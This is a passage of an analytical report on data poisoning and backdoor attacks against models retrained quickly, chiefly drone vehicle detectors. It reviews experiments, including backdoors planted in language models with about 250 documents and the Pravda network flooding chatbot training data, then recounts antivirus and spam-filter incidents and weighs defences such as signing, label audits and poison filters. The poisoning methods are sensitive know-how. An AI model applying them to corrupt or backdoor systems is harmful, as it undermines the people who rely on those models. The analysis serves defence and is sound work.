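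Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested this danger in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. The defender has a classifier and a separate drift detector, which picks out files unlike those in the training data. Analysts inspect and label the most unusual files, and the defender adds them to the training set and retrains both models from scratch. The attacker, who knows 10 percent of the original training data, uploads harmless programs containing a chosen pattern. The analysts correctly label these programs as harmless, and the attacker hopes that the new classifier will treat the pattern as a sign of harmlessness. Later the attacker adds the pattern to malware.

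With only 100 poisoned files, the retrained Windows classifier let through between 87 and 100 percent of malware carrying the attacker's pattern, depending on the pattern's design. Most of the effect came from evasion, since the same patterns fooled the classifier about as often before any poisoning. The table compares the two cases for the classifier alone. The shares are approximate and assume equal numbers of malicious and harmless files after balancing.

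| Data and strength of the pattern | Poisoned files | Share of training data | Malware passed without poisoning | Malware passed after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, strongest | 100 | 0.3% | 96–100% | 87–100% |
| Windows, weakest | 1,000 | 3% | 78–79% | 74–86% |
| Android, strongest | 500 | 0.6% | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Android, weakest | 4,000 | 5% | 71–72% | 87–88% |

Poisoning clearly helped the attack on Android with the weakest pattern, where it took 4,000 files to raise the success rate by about 15 percentage points. In the Windows tests the gain was small or absent. The experiment also favours the attacker, because it assumes that every file added during retraining is poisoned.

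The drift detector made the attack even harder, because the malware had to fool the classifier and also stay out of the 500 files that looked most unusual. In several set-ups, adding more poisoned files lowered the overall success rate. The drift detector compresses each file into a short code and places similar files close together. When it had many poisoned files to tell apart, it could not fit them all near the typical harmless file, so it placed every file with the pattern farther away, where it looked unusual. Yang and colleagues saw this most clearly when the code was short.

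Attackers of such a pipeline need training examples that look unusual enough for someone to select, but their later attack has to look ordinary. They would face the same two conditions against a frontline team that favours frames on which the old detector failed. Experiments that add poison directly to the training set do not test whether anyone would select it. In one such experiment, reported in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (Shapira, Rosenberg and Shabtai, 2020), enough poison reduced the detection of chosen malware from 99.23 percent to zero.

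### Vehicles in thermal and military images

Experiments on object detectors are closer to the military task, but they usually involve one round of training. Two of them reached very different results. In *Physical Backdoor*, Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024) attacked detectors that find cars and people in thermal images, using a warm or cold patch on the car as the pattern. Liezenga and colleagues at TNO put a coloured patch on pictures of cars, military trucks and tanks, and tried to make the detector label everything as a truck.

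| Share of images poisoned | Thermal images: cars taken for people | Military vehicles: objects taken for trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53% | Not tested |
| 2% | 85% | Not tested |
| 5% | 93% | Not tested |
| 10% | 97% | Not tested |
| 20% | 98% | 5–10% |
| 30% | Not tested | 17–39% |
| 40% | Not tested | 37–50% |

The ranges for military vehicles cover different patch sizes on one of the two models TNO tested. The other model reached 52 percent at a poison rate of 40 percent, but its F1 score on clean pictures fell from 94 to 72, a drop that any test would reveal. In the thermal experiment, a poison rate of 2 percent lowered the detector's score for cars by only about one point.

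The placement of the pattern probably explains much of the difference. Yin and colleagues put it on every car in a poisoned image and scaled it to the car's size, so it always appeared with a car. TNO put a partly transparent patch in the corner of the image, often far from any vehicle, and changed the labels of the whole image. Its detector seems to have learned mainly from the false labels, since it misclassified clean images as trucks about as often as images with the patch, and sometimes more often. TNO's dataset was also small, with 1,456 images against the 13,460 thermal images Yin and colleagues used.

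TNO's study also repeated the attack from *BadDet*, which succeeded 49 and 76 percent of the time on two large collections of everyday photographs at a poison rate of 30 percent. On military vehicles, the attack never succeeded more than 29 percent of the time against the same type of detector at that rate. The study used one small dataset for this test, and a better-placed patch might have worked.

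The thermal attack also worked with real objects. For less than five dollars, the researchers built an electric heater behind an ordinary-looking sign, then filmed it at a car park and a road junction. The attack succeeded up to 98 percent of the time, and they could turn the backdoor on and off by changing the heater's temperature. But about 20 percent of the training images contained the heater, and the images came from a few scenes filmed with one camera. A detector that has memorised those scenes may fail to recognise the same heater in a different setting, such as a forest.

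These attacks changed the labels as well as the pictures, which *DETOUR* (2026) describes as the classic way to plant a backdoor in a detector. A crew in the field cannot change the labels, so it would need an honest labeller to make the mistake the attack needs many times. The heater does not make that mistake more likely, because a car with a warm sign on it still looks like a car.

Experiments on face recognition suggest that physical objects can work as backdoor triggers. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used everyday objects that people wore or held while being photographed, so nobody had to edit the images, and the attacks were effective. This result may not carry over to drone reconnaissance, because faces fill most of the frame, while a vehicle seen from a drone may be a few dozen pixels long and a pattern on its roof only two or three.

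The review *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) covers backdoors in models that classify satellite images or divide them into types of land. The experiments used patterns that researchers added to the images digitally. They provide little evidence about models that find small vehicles in drone video, which is a different task.

### Published attacks under harder conditions

Attacks that keep the labels correct would suit a frontline enemy better, but they are fragile. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) repeated four such attacks under conditions close to those in the original papers and got success rates of 69 to 92 percent. They then changed one condition at a time.

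The success rates of two of the attacks fell from 92 and 88 percent to 51 and 19 percent when the defender used a common training method and randomly flipped and cropped the pictures, as most developers do. Some attacks aim to make the model misclassify one specific photograph, and mirroring that photograph cut one such attack's success rate to 7 percent. A real vehicle never looks exactly the same twice, so this kind of attack would be nearly useless in the field. Some supposedly clean pictures also had distortions that a labeller could easily see.

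The researchers then built a standard test in which a defender takes a finished network, freezes most of it and trains the last layer on 2,500 pictures, 25 of them poisoned. When the attacker didn't know which network the defender used, no attack succeeded more than 10 percent of the time, or more than 10.5 percent on a second set of pictures. When the attacker did know, the best attack succeeded 85 percent of the time on the first set and 100 percent on the second.

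A team can therefore gain a lot by keeping its base model secret. Many teams fine-tune well-known public models, and an enemy who recovers a drone may be able to identify which one it uses. Retraining more than the last layer should make the result harder for an attacker to predict, though the standard test did not include this.

Most of the attacks succeeded 4 percent of the time or less when the network was trained from scratch. But one of the newer attacks succeeded 26 percent of the time on the first set of pictures and 32 percent on the second, and another reached 44 percent on the second. The older attacks were weak, and Schwarzschild and colleagues expected stronger ones to follow.

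### Poison that the model labels itself

Labelling is slow, so developers sometimes give a model a few labelled pictures and many more without labels. The model guesses the missing labels and learns from its own guesses. Nicholas Carlini showed in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) that an attacker can poison this process without changing any labels.

The attacker chooses a picture for the finished model to misclassify, then uploads a series of blended pictures that changes step by step from a correctly recognised example of another class into the chosen picture. The model labels the first pictures correctly, then applies the same label to each successive picture until it reaches the target. Poisoning 0.1 percent of the unlabelled data was enough for the attack to work, and the more accurate learning methods were generally more vulnerable.

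Carlini's attacker edits files, but a drone video can contain a similar series of images naturally, for example when a vehicle gradually disappears under branches. If the model keeps its first label as the vehicle becomes harder to see, an early mistake can spread through the whole clip. This might happen by accident, and nobody appears to have tested whether an enemy could cause it deliberately.

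The later experiments with student models described in the previous section make it plausible that a detector used to suggest labels could also pass on a backdoor. However, people who correct the suggestions would weaken the effect.

### Partners who exchange updates instead of footage

Allies that do not want to share footage could use federated learning. Each partner trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changed parameters to a central server, which averages them. The server and the other partners cannot check the footage because they never see it.

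A dishonest partner can manipulate the model update it sends as well as supply bad pictures. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan and colleagues had one participant scale up its update so that it outweighed the others in the average. After a single round, the shared model had a working backdoor.

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that many experiments in this line of research give the attacker an unrealistically large share of the participants. In a commercial system with millions of phones, an attacker would struggle to control even 0.1 percent of them. At shares that small, attacks meant to lower the model's overall accuracy did little harm when simple defences were in place.

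Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument is convincing for phones but applies poorly to armies. If twelve companies or allied forces train a model together, one compromised member makes up 8 percent of the participants. The study also looked at attacks that reduce overall accuracy, whereas a hostile state might prefer a backdoor. But an alliance knows who its members are and can investigate a strange update, which is hardly possible with anonymous phones. Ukraine's current scheme avoids the problem by bringing the companies to the data.

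### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples matter?

Pooling footage from many units dilutes the poisoned frames with clean ones. This protects a model if the attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training data, but not if it depends on the number of poisoned frames.

The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples can matter, rather than their share of the training data, comes from language models. In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and added documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to plant the backdoor in models of every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They found a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

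Experiments on images do not settle whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training set matters more. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the share at 1 percent and changed the size of the training set, so the number of poisoned images changed too. Attack success rates varied a lot but followed no consistent trend, and they concluded that the percentage alone is a poor way to compare attacks. The thermal experiment increased the number and the share together, so its results cannot separate the two effects.

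The two detector studies show that neither the share nor the number of poisoned images is enough by itself to predict whether an attack will succeed. With 2 percent of the thermal set poisoned, or about 270 images, the attack succeeded 85 percent of the time. With 20 percent of TNO's set poisoned, or at most about 290 images, it succeeded no more than 10 percent of the time. What the attacker did to each image made a bigger difference than how many images were poisoned.

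The figure of 250 may not hold for a drone's detector, for several reasons. The detector is far smaller than the smallest of Souly's models. A large language model typically trains on most of its text once, while TNO's detectors trained on the same pictures 30 times, so each bad picture had 30 chances to influence them. It is also unclear what counts as one poisoned sample, since one poisoned frame may contain ten vehicles, and frames from one flight are often near-duplicates.

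The protection that clean data offers also depends on the type of attack. Souly's trigger phrase did not occur in the clean text, so the clean text never contradicted the lesson that gibberish follows it. A painted disc that appears only in poisoned images would be similar, and pooling data might offer little protection against it. But other crews' footage may contradict the false labels on the disguised air defence vehicle from the section on data sharing. In that case, the attack's success should depend on the poisoned share of the pictures of that vehicle, not of all 5 million frames.

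### The distance to a frontline pipeline

None of these experiments tests repeated retraining of a model that detects vehicles from the air. The ANTIDOTE experiments retrained repeatedly, but on network traffic, and the thermal and military studies trained their vehicle detectors only once. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, still lists poisoning a model gradually over several learning cycles as a topic for future research. It also suggests that continually updated models resist traditional poisoning better, which is consistent with the fading of backdoors that Guo observed but not with the damage that Pawlak and colleagues measured.

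Because of some of these differences, the experiments overstate the danger. Attackers in the experiments often change labels at will, know part of the training data or supply every new example. A crew with paint and netting normally has none of these advantages. A real team retraining a model also looks at strange results and talks to the pilots.

Other differences have the opposite effect. Most experiments start with a large, clean and correctly labelled dataset, whereas frontline labels contain honest mistakes that make a deliberately false label harder to spot. Researchers usually know what normal performance looks like and have clean images to measure it with. They also hold the honest data constant while they attack. The ANTIDOTE researchers had to do this because real traffic kept changing, but an army cannot hold its frontline data constant.

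An army with a dated archive could run a better experiment. It could train a new detector for each week of a year's old footage, in order, and compare the results with a second series trained after its own crews had added staged scenes to the footage. The staged scenes would have to pass through the usual selection and be labelled by people who did not know about the test. The trial would show how many staged frames people select, how many they label wrongly and how many weeks the mistake lasts in the detectors. Ukraine has the footage, labellers and vehicles to run it.

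## Recorded attacks on civilian systems that update quickly

Until somebody runs such a trial, real attacks are the next best evidence. Nobody has publicly confirmed in English-language sources that an enemy poisoned a military model retrained in wartime, though Ukrainian or Russian sources might describe a case. In November 2026, Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco warned in *The Data Is the Target* that AI analysis of large amounts of data makes data corruption a possible military strategy.

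Civilian companies have recorded attacks on spam filters and antivirus products, which resemble a frontline pipeline in that they update often, learn from pooled data and face opponents who adapt.

### Why the lack of a military case proves little

Both sides would have reasons to keep a successful attack secret. The Lieber Institute article on poisoning Chinese and Russian military AI argues that the United States should do it covertly, and an attacker that revealed its success would prompt the victim to clean its data. The victim would not want to tell the attacker what had worked, or to alarm the companies and allies that train on the same data.

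The victim might also not know that its system was poisoned. The security company CrowdStrike lists warning signs of poisoning, including an unexplained decline in performance over time and a sudden rise in wrong decisions. Ordinary drift produces the same signs, as it did in Zvook's spring recordings.

To tell the two apart, an investigator would need the old training frames, their label history and earlier versions of the model. They could then remove the suspect frames, retrain and see whether the error disappears. A team that releases a model every week has little time for this, and a strike drone often destroys the evidence when it explodes. Counts are missing even for civilian systems. *Data poisoning*, a web page from the security vendor Vectra AI, reports that no analyst or survey source the company checked gives a figure for how often poisoning happens.

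The lack of public reports is some evidence against a crude poisoning campaign. Researchers have publicised other Russian tricks, such as the zebra-striped trucks, so an attack that made many detectors fail at once would probably have become public too. A backdoor or a small blind spot might have stayed unreported. Any future report would need careful checking, because the best-known claim about false footage in DELTA was a Russian fabrication.

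### Gmail's spam filter

When a Gmail user marks a message as "not spam", Gmail can use that report as a training label. Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups exploit this by regularly reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. Google recorded at least four large attempts to do this between late November 2017 and early 2018.

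A spammer can send a message from one account and report on it from another. Unlike a vehicle crew at the front, the spammer therefore controls both the training example and its label.

Google detected the campaigns itself, but Bursztein does not say how quickly the false reports reached the filter or whether any spam got through because of them. The defences he recommends include limiting how much any small group of users can contribute to the training data, comparing each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and holding back a classifier that fails on a fixed set of curated messages. He does not say which defences stopped these four attempts. Gmail also combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so an attacker who skewed one classifier would still have had to get past the others.

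This account is good evidence that the attempts took place, because it comes from someone with access to Google's own data and Google had little reason to invent attacks on its product. It is not evidence that any of them worked, but Google might have preferred not to discuss any that did.

### How antivirus companies copied each other's mistakes

New malicious programs appear faster than people can examine them, so antivirus companies automate the work and share files. Many of the files pass through VirusTotal, a Google service that scans each uploaded file with many antivirus products and shares the results with the companies that make them.

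Sharing saves work but also spreads errors. In 2010 the Russian company Kaspersky Lab publicised an experiment in which it told VirusTotal that ten harmless files were malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared them dangerous, according to a Reuters report carried by iTnews as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. A statement by Kaspersky Lab (2015) puts the number of files at 20, perhaps because the company flagged only half of them.

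Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, ran a similar test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. He said seven antivirus products flagged the files at first and half of the products did a week later, although Dr.Web itself never flagged them. Anyone who counted each detection as independent evidence would have grown more confident that the files were dangerous as the mistake spread.

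### The attack on Microsoft in March 2013

On 7 March 2013 Microsoft's antivirus software began flagging three legitimate programs as malicious, including an installer for a Brother printer and a service from Epson. The error affected hundreds of thousands of customers. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) traced it to hundreds of files that had entered Microsoft's systems one day earlier. Somebody had made these files by inserting fragments of the patterns that antivirus products use to recognise malware into clean programs.

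Microsoft's automated system flagged the altered files as suspicious and wrote a new detection rule for them. The rule relied on harmless code that the altered files shared with the originals, so it matched the originals too. Although the system generated rules rather than adjusting a neural network, the planted examples caused it to misclassify legitimate files, as they would with a poisoned detector.

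Customers noticed the problem before Microsoft did. Dennis Batchelder, who directed the company's anti-malware research, told Reuters that many called to complain about the printer software and that finding the cause took roughly six hours. Microsoft corrected the detections within eight hours. The fast pipeline that had carried the poison from entry to customers in a day delivered the repair just as quickly. A slower release schedule would have given staff more time to spot the files before release, but any error they missed would have lasted longer without an emergency update.

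According to Batchelder and Jia's *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (2013), the attacker had sent about 300 altered files by 12 April, through VirusTotal and over a network that hides the sender. Many companies passed the files on and wrote detections for them. A second wave of about 2,000 junk files began on 29 April. It was apparently meant to find weaknesses in the detection rules, and it almost caused another false detection.

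Two of the planted files later appeared in the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products. The laboratory checks the files it receives but relies on the companies that supply them. A product could therefore have improved its score by flagging a worthless file.

Microsoft narrowed its rules for suspicious files and began monitoring incoming reports for anomalies. It also required partners to state where shared files came from, and its automated system stopped giving credit for other companies' detections. The last two changes addressed the unstated origins and the copying that had let a few hundred files spread across the industry.

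This is the best documented of these cases. Microsoft, the victim, described it publicly within seven months, including dates, file counts and its own mistakes. It found six suspicious events in three months of records but could not establish whether anyone had gone on to use the technique against a specific company.

### Files that did no harm until an update

Kaspersky Lab says it was a victim too, and that in its case the damage came much later. In his blog post *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, co-founder Eugene Kaspersky (2015) writes that over several months the company received several dozen copies of legitimate programs to which somebody had added malicious code. They were versions of the gaming platform Steam, the Chinese messaging program QQ and a game centre from the Russian company Mail.ru. Kaspersky Lab's system correctly classed them as malicious and stored them in its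 database.

In November 2012 the owners of the real programs released updates. Kaspersky Lab's products flagged the new versions as malicious because they closely resembled the doctored files in the database. The company then changed its detection algorithms, but doctored files kept arriving through 2013.

The files were correctly labeled and caused no visible errors for months, until an ordinary change in the outside world triggered the fault. A team that watched its model for only a week after adding new data could have missed this kind of attack.

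Other companies reported similar files. AVG's former chief technology officer described waves of bad samples that came about four times a year for some four years and stopped after the company added filters and improved its detection engine. Avast found doctored network drivers in many language versions. The damage is hard to total because, as security executives told Reuters, antivirus software produces false alarms for many reasons and companies catch many incidents after only a few customers are affected.

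### Who planted the files

In August 2015, Reuters quoted two anonymous former Kaspersky Lab employees who accused the company of tricking Microsoft, AVG, Avast and other rivals in this way for more than ten years, most often between 2009 and 2013. They said Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish companies that copied its detections. Staff allegedly spent weeks or months at a time studying competitors' software to find out how to fool it.

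Kaspersky Lab denied ever running a secret campaign of this kind. Two weeks later, Reuters described a July 2009 email in which Eugene Kaspersky appeared to say he wanted to "smack" AVG with false detections. Kaspersky Lab responded that the emails "may not be legitimate" and repeated its denial.

The public evidence does not establish who was responsible. The evidence against Kaspersky Lab includes accounts from two sources who said they had inside knowledge, and an email that is damaging if real. But the former employees would not describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer case. Even though Sharov had reason to welcome a competitor's embarrassment, he questioned the timing of the accusations and said it was not clear that Kaspersky Lab had attacked anyone deliberately.

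The attacks are well established, whoever carried them out. Antivirus makers met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss them but did not identify a culprit. Batchelder had told Microsoft's staff not to look for one, because the weakness needed fixing in any case. An army could likewise repair its data without first finding out who or what had corrupted it, though it would also want to know whether it had a traitor or had filmed a decoy.

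### The VirusTotal case in MITRE's catalogue

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. None of its first 14 cases has a military target, and ten are exercises by researchers. One of the four real incidents is "VirusTotal Poisoning", dated 2020.

Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Somebody had uploaded many samples within a short time. The samples shared between 74 and 98 percent of their code and all had the same compile time, which is when a program was built. The researchers concluded that somebody had used a tool to generate them from a single original. Some of the variants could not run, but antivirus products still assigned them to the ransomware family.

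MITRE's entry does not identify a model that learned from these files, a customer who was harmed or a culprit, and it describes no repair and lists no references. It shows that somebody contaminated a shared source of training data, perhaps only while trying out a tool. The word "poisoning" in its title implies more than the description supports.

Each file looked like ordinary ransomware on its own, and McAfee's researchers saw the pattern only when they compared upload times, build times and code across the whole group. Grouping drone footage by time and place could expose staged scenes in the same way.

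The weakness still exists. In laboratory work from 2026, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues made antivirus products mislabel harmless programs and used the false labels to poison malware classifiers.

### Tay, and a doubt about what it learned

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users from the forum 4chan sent it abusive messages in a coordinated attack, and it began to write similar messages to others. The failure was easy to detect because everybody could see it. Microsoft fixed it by switching Tay off within 24 hours, and apologised.

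MITRE lists the attack on Tay as poisoning because Tay's conversations could influence it directly, but Microsoft did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a common belief that users told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it then learned the phrases as well as repeating them. Whenever Tay only repeated a phrase, its training had nothing to do with the result. The case is good evidence of what happens when nobody reviews user input, but weaker evidence about poisoned training data.

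### The Pravda network and the missing link to training

Russia-linked actors publish material that AI systems are likely to collect. In February 2024 VIGINUM, France's agency for tracking online foreign interference, exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. The network, now usually called Pravda, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, or almost 10,000 a day, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model. Investigators concluded that its main purpose was apparently to flood language models' training data, since the sites did not seem meant for human readers.

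NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, then tested ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated false narratives from the network about a third of the time. The audit supports a narrower conclusion than CEPA's *Russian Propaganda Infects AI Chatbots*, which treats the result as proof that the tactic succeeds. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat an article it has just found, without having trained on it. The proportion also depends on which questions the auditors asked, so it does not apply to ordinary conversations.

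Researchers could test whether training was the cause by switching off web search and comparing two models that differ only in whether their training data included the network's articles. Without such a test, the evidence shows that the articles exist and that chatbots repeat some of their content, but not that the articles have changed a model.

The developers of TildeOpen removed the network's known domains from their training data. This is easy once somebody has identified the sources, but it doesn't catch new domains or copies on other sites. The network suggests that Russia-linked actors are willing to produce material in bulk for machines to read, but it is not evidence that Russia has planted false drone video.

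### What carries over to a front

The antivirus attacks made products flag harmless programs, and customers complained within hours. An enemy hiding its carriers would instead try to make the model miss them. A drone crew that never sees a carrier has nothing to report, so an army could take much longer than Microsoft to notice the attack. Spam filters can also be made to miss their targets, but users see the spam that gets through and can report it.

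The danger of copied labels carries over almost unchanged to the companies that train on Ukraine's shared frames.

Anyone could upload files to VirusTotal anonymously and at almost no cost, whereas an enemy crew that stages a scene to poison the training data has to commit a vehicle and may lose it to a drone. Attempts should therefore be rarer at the front than against email filters, but each could matter more.

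Frontline data is also harder to verify. Microsoft could compare an altered printer program with the genuine one, byte by byte, but there is no original to compare with a shape under netting. A strike on the wrong vehicle is also irreversible, whereas Microsoft's customers could get their printer software back.

The largest difference is the amount of honest feedback. Gmail had 1.5 billion monthly users, according to a Google post that the email marketing site Badsender translated. If one in a thousand of them corrected the filter on a given day, Google would receive 1.5 million reports. A spammer with 100,000 fake accounts, each filing one report, would supply about 6 percent of the total, and Google could reduce that share by giving less weight to reports from new or suspicious accounts.

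The hypothetical drone team has 40 frames of netted carriers. If it adopted Bursztein's advice and let no single crew supply more than 5 percent of the examples, it would need footage from at least 20 crews. If only three crews have filmed the new netting, the team must either break this rule or train without the frames it needs most.

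## Which checks fit into a cycle of days or weeks

A team with 40 frames from three crews can check them, even if it cannot request more trustworthy footage. The main limit is usually people's time, because somebody has to look at the doubtful images one by one, while a computer can verify signatures or compare two models overnight. For illustration, the calculations in this section assume that a person needs 30 seconds to check an image and that one training run takes three hours.

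### Signed recordings and second views

The earliest check begins while the drone is recording. Its computer calculates a short fingerprint of each video file and signs it with a secret key, and the receiving server verifies the signature. Verification fails if anyone later edits the pixels or the recording time. If labellers and engineers also sign their changes, the provenance record shows who drew each bounding box and when.

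Verifying a signature takes seconds and needs no human attention. Most of the work is installing keys on thousands of drones and cancelling the keys of drones that crash behind enemy lines. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers encrypt their onboard AI software to make reverse engineering harder, and a signing key would need at least as much protection.

A signature proves which device recorded a scene, but not that the scene was genuine, so a video of an inflatable tank can carry a valid signature. Signing should therefore stop doctored files and forged dates, but not decoys. Experiments on poisoning defences usually start with a finished dataset, so they don't measure how many attacks signing would prevent.

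Hershkovitz recommends that agencies require provenance when somebody creates a dataset, not only when a model goes into service. This is good advice because a team can't later limit one crew's share of the data, or retrain without that crew's footage, unless it knows which frames the crew supplied. Clips from social media arrive unsigned, so the team could keep them separate and avoid relying on them alone for any new type of vehicle.

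Comparing recordings from different sensors or units can expose some of the staged scenes that signatures cannot. A decoy that looks like a tank in daylight may be cold in a thermal image, and a second crew filming from the side may see that it has no tracks. Software matches recordings by time and place, and a person reviews the matching pairs. At a minute per pair, 40 pairs take 40 minutes.

However, many frames will have no second view, and a real tank that has stood still all night is cold too. An enemy can also put a cheap heater inside the decoy, like the one in the thermal experiment. Agreement between two crews is reassuring only if the enemy would have had difficulty fooling both.

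### How many labels to audit

In a random label audit, a second person labels randomly chosen frames without seeing the original labels, and the team compares the two versions. If a share *p* of the frames is bad, the chance that *n* random frames include at least one bad frame is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Share of bad frames | 300 frames (2.5 hours) | 3,000 frames (25 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
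| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.02% | 6% | 45% |

The result depends heavily on which data the team audits. The attacker's 20 frames in the running example are 1 percent of the new batch, but only about 0.02 percent of the batch and the archive combined. A team that spends a morning auditing the new batch will almost certainly find some of the bad frames, but it probably won't if it spends that morning on the combined data.

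The checker also has to recognise a bad frame. If the checker recognises only half of the bad frames, the 95 percent chance falls to 78 percent. The team can measure how well the checker does by hiding frames with known errors among the others in the sample and counting how many the checker catches.

If labellers get 3 percent of frames wrong by mistake, a sample of 300 will contain about nine honest errors alongside about three of the attacker's. The team can't tell the two kinds apart by examining errors one at a time, so it should look at what the errors have in common. Three wrong labels on netted carriers filmed by one crew on one afternoon deserve more attention than nine spread over the whole front.

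Random sampling is also a poor way to check the data on a rare vehicle. A sample of 300 from the hypothetical batch would contain only about six of the 40 netted carriers. One person can check all 40 in 20 minutes, and a second person can repeat the check in another 20. This double check is probably the best use of time in a very short cycle.

Even a complete audit can miss clean-label poisoning, and a good decoy may fool the second labeller as it fooled the first. Showing the second labeller several seconds of video around each frame helps a little with decoys, since a real truck may drive away.

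### Filters that look for poisoned examples

Statistical filters search for images that a model processes unusually. The team first trains a model on the suspect data and records its internal representation of every image, a long list of numbers. One older method, spectral signatures, finds the direction in which these representations vary most and discards the images farthest along it. Another, activation clustering, divides the images into two groups and treats one as suspicious. Each method needs about one extra training run, plus time for someone to review the flagged images.

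How well these filters work depends on the attack. In a comparison in *RPP* (2026), spectral signatures flagged 93 percent of the images poisoned with BadNets, which uses a simple patch. Against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, the method flagged only 12 percent of the poisoned images, along with 8.5 percent of the clean ones. Activation clustering did worse than random selection against Narcissus, flagging 9 percent of the poisoned images and 27 percent of the clean ones.

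An attacker who expects a filter can design poison to pass it. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) placed poisoned examples close to one another, so that each had similar neighbours and none stood out. They also chose examples that satisfied the filters' rules. This attack requires precise control over the examples, such as someone who can edit the files would have.

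A newer filter uses a few trusted images for comparison. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, try to rebuild each suspect image's representation *h* as a mixture of the representations *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on of trusted images with the same label. The part that the mixture cannot reproduce is the residual,

*r* = *h* − (*α*₁*h*₁ + *α*₂*h*₂ + …)

where the weights *α* are never negative, add up to 1 and are chosen separately for each image. A large residual can simply mean that an image is unusual. The method therefore looks for a class in which many residuals point in the same direction, as they would if the images shared a hidden pattern. It then flags the images in that class that lie farthest in that direction, with a threshold calculated from the trusted images.

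With 30 trusted images per class, SCR found at least 98 percent of the poisoned images in every test, across twelve attacks and three standard sets of small photographs. On average, it flagged fewer than 2 percent of clean images. When Yang and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained, the average attack success rate fell below 1 percent. Removing the same number of images at random left the rate at about 60 percent or more.

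When poison is rare, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can flag as many clean examples as poisoned ones. In one test with 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, the filter SCR flagged about 490 poisoned images and about 500 clean ones. Deleting everything it flagged would discard those clean images too, but a person could review all the flagged images in about eight hours.

SCR would also be hard to use on new equipment. The hypothetical team has 40 frames of netted carriers, so to get 30 trusted examples it would have to trust most of the frames it wants to check. If it used older pictures of uncovered carriers instead, the new netting would itself be a pattern that many images share but the trusted ones lack. The filter might then discard the unpoisoned frames that the team needs most. The published tests do not cover this problem, because their trusted images and clean training images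 come from the same collections.

### Do detectors fail below 1 percent poison?

Hershkovitz writes that even the best detectors do only slightly better than chance at realistic poison rates and have particular trouble below 1 percent. The only evidence cited for this is *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025), which tested neither images nor poison rates below 1 percent. Filtering would waste time in any retraining cycle if the claim were generally true, but this study is too narrow to show that.

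Improta poisoned between 5 and 20 percent of the training data for three models that write code, replacing safe code with vulnerable code that did the same job. The attack used no trigger. At a poison rate of 20 percent, the best F1 score was 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for activation clustering. Software that searches code for known security flaws reached 0.70, but it has no obvious equivalent for pictures of vehicles. The study is good evidence that common filters perform poorly against poison without a special pattern.

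The SCR experiments include five tests below 1 percent. The table gives the share of poisoned images that three of the detectors found. PSBD switches off random parts of a model and measures how its predictions change. Confusion Training adds deliberately mislabelled clean images, which makes ordinary content hard to learn but leaves a backdoor easy.

| Images and attack | Poison rate | PSBD | Confusion Training | SCR |
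|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, BAAT | 0.1% | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet, TaCT | 0.2% | 9% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet, BAAT | 0.25% | 0.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet, Adap-Blend | 0.3% | 3% | 85% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100, TaCT | 0.5% | 3% | 95% | 100% |

PSBD fits Hershkovitz's description because in most of these tests it flagged poisoned images about as often as clean ones, or less often. The other two filters don't fit it, although Confusion Training failed completely once. A team that chose a single filter by its average score could therefore be badly exposed to a particular attack.

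The low poison rates in the table also make detection look harder than it was. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) argues that the share that matters is the poisoned share of the target class. If poison is a share *p* of the whole dataset and the class was originally a share *q*, that figure is *p* / (*q* + *p*). For example, if real trucks make up 10 percent of all images and false trucks make up 1 percent, about 9 percent of the truck class is poisoned. In the BAAT tests, which keep the labels correct, the poison was only 0.1 and 0.25 percent of the data but 10 and 50 percent of the target class. These results therefore give little indication of how well the checks would find a few bad frames among thousands of ordinary trucks.

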